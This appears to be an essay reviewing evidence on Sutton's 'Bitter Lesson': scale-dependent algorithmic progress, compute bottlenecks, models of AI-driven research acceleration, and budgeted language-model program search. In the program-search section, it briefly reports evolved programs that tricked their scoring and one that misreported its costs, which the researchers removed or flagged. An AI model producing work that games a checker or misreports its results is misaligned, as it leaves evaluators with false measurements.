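Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" draws advice for researchers from the histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which followed a similar pattern. Researchers first built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning methods that could use far more computing power. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge researchers had worked hard to encode turned out to matter little or even to get in the way. Sutton attributed this mainly to the falling price of computation. Adding knowledge is sensible for a researcher who assumes a fixed computer, but more computing power becomes available over a slightly longer period.

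The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in a post called "A Better Lesson". He argued that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. A convolutional network, the type that transformed computer vision, can recognise a cat in any part of a picture because its designers built it to treat all parts of the picture alike. Similarly, somebody had to invent Monte Carlo tree search before Go programs could benefit from faster machines.

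Brooks's reply is correct but does not refute most of Sutton's advice. Sutton claimed that some inventions last longer than others and that the lasting ones improve as compute grows, not that compute makes invention unnecessary. But the reply is decisive about what compute achieves alone. In every case in Sutton's essay, people found a new method and gave it more compute, so the history cannot show how the old methods would have performed on the new machines.

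The cases are also all successes. Levin's universal search is fully general and can use any amount of compute, yet ten times as much barely helps it. Knuth's plain backtracking solver gained nothing from twenty years of better hardware. "General methods that use compute" is therefore too broad a description of what succeeded. The successful methods happened to suit the structure of real problems, and researchers often recognised them only after trying them at scale.

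Sutton has doubted that large language models are a success for the bitter lesson, though they seem an obvious one. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text that people wrote. He expected them to reach the limits of that text and eventually lose to systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which uses the results of the models' own attempts. But those models still start from human text, so their progress doesn't settle whether Sutton is right.

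### Improvements that grow with scale

Language models allow a better test than most historical records do, because researchers can retrain old designs with different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from the published results of hundreds of models that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

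The researchers began by training a small modern model and removing one improvement at a time. Most improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to a new network design, made training 7.9 times more efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes the researchers could not test, such as better training data, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

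They then trained models of different sizes and found most of what was missing. Before 2017, developers commonly used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The Transformer, introduced that year, can refer back directly to any earlier word in the passage. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues measured how the error in predicting the next word fell as compute grew. After they subtracted the part of the error that no model could remove, the rest was proportional to

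- compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM
- compute^(−0.093) for the Transformer

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. For an LSTM to match a Transformer's error, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Giving a Transformer ten times the compute therefore improves it as much as giving an LSTM about 24 times the compute. The Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at a lower level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one.

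The other change that depended on scale was a correction to how developers divide extra compute between more parameters and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 a DeepMind team, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. OpenAI's recommendation wasted little compute at the sizes it had tested, but wasted more as models grew.

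Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to the largest training runs of 2023 and calculate a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the researchers measure each one's share of the gain by its logarithm. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which both depend on scale, together account for 88 per cent.

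The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took tens of thousands of times less compute to train than the 2023 runs to which the result is extrapolated. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and another way of drawing the curves gives a far wider range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers but hardly any on large LSTMs, so LSTMs with better settings might do better than these did. The two scale-dependent changes remained the main source of the gain in all of these variations, so that finding is more secure than the total.

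If the benefit of an idea depends on how much compute is available, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two. If developers had adopted the Transformer while computers were much less powerful, it would have made training about eight times more efficient, and the rest of the improvement would have appeared later, as compute grew. If they had adopted it only in 2023, it would have made training hundreds of times more efficient at once. The final models would be identical, but an observer would credit the hardware in the first case and the idea in the second. The same was true of the satisfiability solvers, since the new machine helped the new programs far more than the old ones.

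The measured speed of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a refinement called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word and halves the compute needed at any size. Compared with an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The growth relative to the LSTM comes entirely from larger computers and requires no new inventions during those years.

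Small developers gained much less from these inventions. With 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the experiments, a decade of better algorithms may have made training only 20 times more efficient, compared with the factor of 32 that Moore's law would have provided over the same period. A researcher with a small computer might also reject an excellent idea because its benefits appear only at a scale too large for them to test.

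Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, agree that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, but suggest another reason. Developers knew that compute would keep growing, so they looked for methods that would suit bigger computers. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record could therefore make new ideas look more dependent on new hardware than they are. It can't show whether this is the case, because compute never stopped growing.

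### Can researchers replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A laboratory that wants to do the same amount of research at the lowest cost will then use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, the ratio will not change, just as a bus company still needs one driver per bus when wages fall.

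The value matters most when one input grows and the other does not. In the standard formula, research output is

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is compute for research, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that the weights are equal and both inputs start at 1. A laboratory then gets a thousand times as much compute but no more researchers. If σ is 2, its output rises 266-fold. If σ is 1, which needs a slightly different formula, output rises 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, output only doubles, and no amount of further compute would raise it beyond that. The same limits apply if the researchers multiply and the compute stays fixed.

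In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, research labour would be almost unlimited, and progress might speed up dramatically without new hardware. If σ is below 1, however, the shortage of compute for experiments would hold progress back. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the change in compute per employee should reveal σ.

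In their basic model, σ is 2.58, which means that researchers and compute replace each other easily. Their other model takes into account that experiments need more compute as leading models grow, because researchers have to test new ideas on models of nearly the same size. It measures compute by the number of such experiments a laboratory can run. In this model, σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

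The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Laboratories do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same in every laboratory and every year, although the second model is supposed to explain changes in that number. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with 90 per cent of its research and development compute going into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs.

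The estimate of 2.58 is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, it dropped to 0.89. That is below 1, the value at which shortages of compute begin to limit progress, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Later work leaves the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on a compute bottleneck as mixed, and the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not cover such a bottleneck.

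### A model of AI improving AI

Cunningham and colleagues found a way to study acceleration without knowing σ. They model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help with research and so lead to better algorithms. In their model, this loop can keep speeding up with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

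- The first is the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They estimate it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appear to have roughly tripled each year.
- Another is the effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems, and estimate that ten times the algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. In the units of their formula, this is 6.5.
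- The last is the amount by which one extra point on the index raises research effort. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Its models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

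This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for a closely related measure of the return to research. If the return were 1.9 instead of 1, the required gain would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent per point, slightly below the survey's 9 per cent.

Scale-dependent progress has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues had no direct measurement of how better algorithms affect capability, so they used the effect of more training compute and assumed that the two are interchangeable. If new algorithms work well only on larger computers, as the Transformer did, they will add less than 6.5 when compute is fixed. At half that value, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 31 per cent. In an extreme version of the model, described in an appendix, algorithms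 help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Once AI systems reached that limit, they would stop improving until more compute was available, even if researchers kept inventing better methods.

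## Experiments that give automated search a fixed budget

Experimenters, unlike people who study historical records, can hold the problem, the trained model and the spending constant and compare what different search procedures find. Language models that write programs suit these experiments because their providers charge by the amount of text processed and a computer can run and score the programs.

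### How language models search for programs

In this kind of search, each candidate is a program. For the 26 circles, the program has to output the centres and radii. It might contain these values or run an optimisation routine to look for them, in which case one search runs inside another.

A researcher writes a prompt that describes the problem, and the language model replies with a program. The computer runs the program, and a checker tests and scores the output. The system stores some of the programs with their scores, puts a few of them into the next prompt and asks the model for a better program. This repeats until the budget runs out. The model's parameters usually stay fixed, so anything learned during the search is in the stored programs.

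In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time, with no memory of earlier attempts, and the researcher keeps the best program. This resembles blind sampling, except that training has made good programs far more likely than they would be by chance.

Sequential sampling shows the model some of its earlier programs. In the version that Gideoni and colleagues tested, the model writes 20 programs, and the system picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors. It adds these three and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds, it starts over.

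Full evolutionary systems, such as AlphaEvolve, keep an archive of high-scoring programs and ask the model to edit or combine them. Many also maintain several separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of this type, has tens of adjustable settings, compared with three for sequential sampling and none for independent sampling.

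Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* that early program search took around a million samples from a language model, while later evolutionary systems need only hundreds. The language models also improved over that period, so this history cannot show how much of the drop came from evolutionary search.

### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

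Gideoni and colleagues tested three methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem on each method. The table gives the best result each method found, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
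| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
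| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve, whose budget is unknown but was probably much larger, on four.

The methods ended close together on most of the problems. On the kissing number problem, the simple methods kept up with ShinkaEvolve only in the sense that all three did badly. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. Mathematicians had a construction with 592 before AlphaEvolve found one with 593, but none of the three methods got past 438 at this budget. The language models tended to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending the known one.

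Another weakness of the comparison is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. Luck could easily have changed some of the nine results. On circle packing, for instance, ShinkaEvolve's score in the table is the record, but it reached the record in only one of three runs in a separate test with a similarly bare prompt. However, the researchers adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it could not compete at the default settings.

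They expect the result to hold for much larger budgets and cite later work on theorem proving that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment. Their own experiments do not test this. They also used models from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of earlier programs, or might need them less.

Two further tests limited the number of programs or the running time instead of the cost. Both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten combinatorial problems when each method could write 50 programs. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a purpose-built system, on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. First drafts in these competitions almost never ran, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model repaired its own errors. Feedback is clearly worth using when a fresh attempt is so unlikely to work.

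### Hints and a better formulation

Two comparisons in the same study are more informative about compute than the comparison between methods. One varied the prompt for circle packing. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes the best known score and advice to put circles at the corners and edges and to set the radii with linear programming. ShinkaEvolve reached the record in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

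If the true success rate without hints is one in three, a researcher would need eight runs without them for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A few lines of advice would then help as much as several times the computing. But with only six runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the hints had no effect and four of the six runs would have succeeded either way, there would still be a one in five chance that all three runs with hints were among the successes.

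The hints did not help the other methods. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling reached only 2.626 and sequential sampling only 2.621, both slightly worse than without it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent errors they had seen it make. In an earlier version of the study, independent sampling did reach the record within 1,000 samples after the researchers supplied a function that calculates the best radii exactly. Prior knowledge can therefore replace much of the search, but only if it addresses the errors that the search method makes.

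The other comparison changed the search space. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. The product of these two distances cannot fall below a certain constant. Any suitable function gives an upper limit on that constant, so lower results are better.

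In AlphaEvolve's formulation, the search adjusts a formula with four terms. Mathematicians had already used this formula to obtain a limit of 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling all improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the formula to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three of their methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit about twenty times as much as search had under the old one.

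Every method stopped at 0.3521, so this was probably the best result possible under the old formulation, and ten times the compute would not have improved it. The new formulation still required search to find the eight coefficients, but a person had chosen to use eight, and none of the search systems could have changed that number.

This is a single problem, chosen by the researchers. On three others, they showed only that shrinking the search space makes results worse. For example, limiting one problem to functions with ten steps lowered the best score from about 0.896 to 0.868. This is less surprising, since a tight enough restriction will hurt any method.

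### When scores contain noise

A checker gives a circle packing the same score every time, but Gideoni and colleagues also studied a task in which scores vary by chance. The candidates were scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer one question. The researchers asked each of 30 questions from a 2024 school mathematics competition three times and selected the scaffold with the most correct answers. They then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

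The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracy of majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, fell by about 5. On the new questions, majority voting beat every scaffold that the searches had selected. When the researchers repeated the original evaluation ten times instead of three, the selected scaffolds looked worse than they had at first, and the evolutionary system and independent sampling were indistinguishable.

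If 50 scaffolds are equally good and chance shifts each measured accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-looking scaffold will on average seem 4.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 equally good scaffolds, the average overestimate grows to 6.5 points. Using extra compute to test more scaffolds would therefore raise the top score without producing a better design.

The alternative is to spend the compute on evaluation. Reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of each question, over twenty times the usual compute. Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing every scaffold roughly and then retesting only the best fifth, which they estimate takes half as much compute as testing them all thoroughly. This approach, combined with a more robust way of comparing the results, let independent sampling find a scaffold that did hold up on new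 questions. That scaffold was about as good as majority voting over ten answers.

### The cost of one proposal

A fixed budget makes a comparison fair only if it measures the computation the methods use. Many studies count proposals (candidate programs). But a model needs more operations to process a prompt that contains earlier programs, because that prompt is longer than one that contains only the problem.

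Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how many more tokens evolutionary search uses than independent sampling. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The researchers ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each pairing of system and task, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. One evolutionary proposal took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Evolution therefore had about six times the budget when both methods made the same number of proposals.

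They then gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed programs that had tricked the scoring. In 12 of the 15 pairings, evolution scored at most 5 per cent better than independent sampling, and in one of those it scored slightly worse. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it scored 23 to 28 per cent better. The goal in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. Small edits can improve a good arrangement many times over, so memory of earlier attempts is valuable.

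In the same data, a final doubling of independent sampling added nothing on circle packing, about 0.4 per cent on two scheduling tasks, 1.4 per cent on Heilbronn and 3.6 per cent on a data-broadcasting task. Evolutionary search was still improving at that point, so a larger budget might have favoured it more.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) is a counterexample. It allowed each method 64 proposals for programs that control mobile networks. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. This comparison again counted proposals rather than tokens, but even if a token budget had allowed prompting more proposals, they would hardly have helped, because its gains had already levelled off.

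Developers often don't compare their systems with random search on an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit that found no such comparison for any of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking.

### Forty runs in place of one

The cleanest evidence on the tenfold question comes from repeating one procedure without changing anything else. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports the expected best score from one run and from forty runs of each evolutionary system. The table gives the results for one system, EvoX.

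| Task | One run | Forty runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to language models | 26.254 | 26.256 | 0.01% |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 | 2.6360 | 0.8% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4255 | 4386 | 3% |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.02955 | 0.03523 | 19% |
| Broadcasting data between data centres | 0.00119 | 0.00182 | 53% |

Forty times the compute raised the score by between almost nothing and about half, depending on the task. The figure of about half may be somewhat too high, because the researchers later found that one EvoX program for that task had misreported its costs. The percentages also measure different things, and on circle packing a gain of 0.8 per cent was enough to go from a mediocre result to the record.

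A system's score can stop rising while the task still has room for improvement. On the first task in the table, EvoX levelled off at 26.256, but another system, AdaEvolve, reached 26.788 with forty runs.

The gain also depends on how a designer divides the budget between starting new runs and continuing old ones. With a tenth of the full budget on that task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. On the transaction task, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 steps. Oved and colleagues could identify the best division only after running every combination, and they say how to predict it is still an open question.

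The ranking of the systems also changed with the budget. On the broadcasting task, with one run EvoX ranked last of the three, and with forty it ranked first. Comparing systems at a single budget can therefore lead someone with a larger budget to choose the wrong one.

### Repeated attempts with a reliable checker

When answers are either right or wrong and a checker can tell which with certainty, a failed attempt costs only money, and the natural measure is the share of problems solved within k attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), a large study of this setting, treats repeated sampling as a way to use more compute when running a model.

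For a single problem, the blind-sampling formula gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. The share of a whole collection solved is the average of that chance over all its problems. Suppose a collection of 100 problems contains

- 20 that the model solves half the time
- 30 that it solves one time in 20
- 30 that it solves one time in 200
- 20 that it can never solve

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved, on average |
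|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 33 |
| 100 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 80 |

Each of the first three tenfold increases adds roughly 20 to 30 solved problems, because each brings a harder group within reach. The fourth adds none. Whether another tenfold increase will help depends on how many problems have a small but non-zero chance of success. Earlier attempts give little information about that, because a problem the model solves one time in 200 usually looks the same after ten attempts as one it can never solve.

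Results for a current model show the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on software tasks, including 29 in game development. The model solved 11 of these on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. If every task had been equally hard, with an 11 in 29 chance of success per attempt, it would have solved about 22 within three attempts. Instead, it solved 10 tasks on all three attempts, 8 on one or two, and 11 on none.

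To estimate such figures from a single batch, researchers use a measure called pass@k. If c of n attempts at a problem succeeded, the estimated chance that k attempts contain at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45 per cent. For code that has to be fast as well as correct, *KEET* (2026) uses a counterpart called speedup@k, the expected gain in speed from k attempts.

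Each attempt can build on the last if the model can see why the last one failed. *PassNet* (2026) had models write compiler passes (routines that rewrite a program to make it run faster) and let them revise their work up to 50 times. With a single evaluation, each model achieved between 31 and 51 per cent of the best score it eventually reached. The highest score was 0.448, well below the 0.706 of Inductor, an existing compiler written by people.

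Mathematical proof has the most reliable checker of any domain, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. A model therefore cannot pass with an argument that merely looks convincing. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had language models work in a simple loop, writing a Lean proof, reading the error messages and trying again until they succeeded or the money ran out. The tests included 100 research conjectures that people had already settled.

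Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 of these with a limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, solved 50 for under $0.30 each and 64 for $4.89. That is about 9 more problems per tenfold increase in budget for Gemini and 12 for DeepSeek. Using a better model had a comparable effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed less than $9 to solve as many as Gemini did for $25. Because companies set the prices, dollars are only a rough measure of the number of operations.

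Like Gideoni and colleagues, Moalla and colleagues found that a simple procedure could match an elaborate one. Their simple loop solved 598 of 672 competition problems at an average cost of $1.08. Goedel-Architect, which breaks each proof into parts and assigns them to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model at $1.47. On five open problems, a single long attempt with the loop sometimes cost less per success than several shorter ones, perhaps because the loop carries forward a summary of what has already failed.

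### The Erdős problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They chose them for difficulty and interest, and stated each one in Lean. All 68 were open in August 2026. They gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none.

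Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with Astra, which bring the total number of problems solved to five, two and a half times as many as in the benchmark run. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, but these ratios may be a misleading guide to what extra spending achieves.

The two figures do not support that conclusion. The additional attempts had larger budgets, but they also used different versions of the agent, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. Some of the money went on settling the same conjectures again, and one was settled six times in total. The $20,000 figure also seems to count only the first $300 of each attempt. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about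 half the real ones. Attempts that ran out of money had actually spent between $545 and $572, so the run cost more than $35,000.

That pricing mistake produced a better comparison. In the benchmark run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, posed by Erdős in 1931, at a real cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because the cost exceeded $300. With the same model, the same agent and one attempt at each problem, a limit of $300 gave two solutions and a limit of about $550 gave three. The comparison is still imperfect, because the agent's display showed about $140 remaining when it had spent its $300, and it might have worked differently if the display had been correct.

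The repeated attempts show how much luck affects a single attempt. Astra settled two of the five conjectures every time it tried, one in two of four attempts, and the other two in one of three attempts each. Settling the same conjecture cost from $47 to $271. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance is probably below 2 per cent, but a few of the conjectures could have a much better chance than the rest.

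Other methods could certainly solve some of them. Epoch AI's benchmark tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, outside the benchmark and its $300 limit.

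## Evidence on imperfect goals and measures

In the Erdős experiments, the models started with exact problem statements and a reliable checker. In architecture or drug development, somebody first has to decide what counts as a good result and find a way to measure it. Extra compute then improves the design only as far as the measure tracks what people want.

### Stating the problem

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six things that make a problem well structured. Simon was an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, and his list describes what a program needs before it can start work:

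- a definite test for proposed solutions that a machine can apply
- a way to represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between
- a way to represent the possible moves from one state to another
- a place for any knowledge the solver may pick up along the way
- an accurate account of how actions affect the outside world, if they do
- few enough computations to make all of this practicable

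Circle packing nearly meets all six conditions, but designing a house initially meets none of them. In Simon's example, the architect starts with little more than the client's family size and a budget, which the architect "will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it. The house could be a geodesic dome or an A-frame, and its materials could include marble or ice. Drawings and models help the architect predict how the building will turn out, but not completely. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

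The architect makes progress by dividing the house into parts. Once the architect thinks of the lowest expected outdoor temperature and the heat the walls will lose, the heating becomes a fairly well-structured problem. The design of the whole house remains poorly structured, because a later decision about the walls can spoil the heating design and the architect may never think of some requirements. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. About fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly clear task, and the hardest stage came when their requirements conflicted.

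Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. He did not measure that fraction, but it limits how much a faster computer can help. Suppose an architect's computer takes a day to optimise a floor plan, and the client then takes a week to study it and ask for changes. Ten such rounds take 80 days, and a computer ten times faster would reduce that to 71.

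For some problems, extra compute can improve the goal itself. Chess has an exact definition of the best move, but finding it takes far too much computation, so programs maximise an approximate score. Simon therefore considered chess partly ill structured. A faster machine can look further ahead, which makes the score a better guide to who will win. Extra compute does not help in this way when the goal depends on a client's preferences, because an architect cannot calculate, for example, that the client would like a south-facing study.

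Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, were more pessimistic about public policy. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, so planners cannot call a policy correct or incorrect, and can call it optimal only with severe qualifications. People's requirements also change as they see solutions. Residents may ask for a bypass to reduce traffic and discover only when it opens that they care more about the noise. A planner with ten times the computing power could compare more routes, but residents would still disagree about how much noise to accept for a shorter drive.

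A capable system might help people discover what they require, and Simon thought this would take no fundamentally new methods. In his scheme, a program works on one well-structured part at a time while another process searches a large memory for further requirements and alternatives. He and a colleague also wrote a program that turned simple written instructions into a form an existing problem solver could use. In 2016, Reed re-examined Simon's argument by comparing puzzles, classroom exercises and design problems. Reed agreed that the same principles apply to all three, but found that they apply differently as problems become less structured.

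Faster computers can also let clients take part in the design process. In 2012, Hanna noted in *The hard problem of design* that computers had become 5,000 times faster in 25 years, and that graphics hardware now let designers see immediately how light would fall on a surface. If an architect's client can watch the plan change during a meeting, ten rounds might take an afternoon instead of 80 days. Hanna admitted that this outlook was optimistic and considered changes in computer architecture "even more crucial" than speed. Still, the possibility is a good reason not to treat the time people spend on requirements as fixed. The client would have to attend, however, and such a meeting wouldn't settle a dispute between residents who want different things.

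### Selecting by a proxy

Designers who know what they want often cannot measure it directly. A drug company wants to know how well a compound treats patients, but it may have to screen thousands of compounds by their effect on cells in a dish. The value of this screening depends on how well that proxy predicts the benefit to patients.

Let T be a candidate's true value and P its proxy score, both in standard deviations above the average. Suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, which is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a useless one. Then

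T = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is the part of the true value that the proxy misses. It averages zero and is independent of P. Choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score selects for a high P but leaves e to chance, so e adds nothing on average. The expected true value of the chosen candidate is therefore

ρ × (expected best of N)

where N is the number of candidates and the expected best of N is the same quantity as in blind sampling, 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. The table gives the expected true value for three correlations.

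| Candidates screened | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 2.19 | 3.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.22 | 2.43 | 3.65 |

Screening a thousand candidates with a correlation of 0.75 gives the same expected result, about 2.43, as screening a million with a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.25, the company would need more than 10²¹ candidates to do as well. For a company with a thousand candidates and a correlation of 0.5, improving the proxy enough to raise the correlation to 0.6 adds 0.32 to the expected result, while screening ten times as many candidates adds 0.31.

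The two ways of reaching 2.43 carry different risks, because the chosen candidate's true value varies more with the weaker proxy. It falls below 1 about 5 per cent of the time with the weaker proxy and about 2 per cent of the time with the better one. An exceptional candidate is also slightly more likely with the weaker proxy.

Scannell and Bosley (2016) applied this kind of calculation to drug discovery, where the assumptions behind the simple formula are doubtful. The formula assumes that the correlation ρ is the same among the highest-scoring compounds as among ordinary ones, but the proxy may be least reliable at the highest scores. It also treats the candidates as independent, but a million variants of one compound offer far less variety than a million unrelated compounds. Companies also have trouble measuring ρ, because they test few compounds in patients, and those few mostly had high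 proxy scores. The formula gives a sound reason to work on the proxy, but it cannot predict how many more drugs a company would find.

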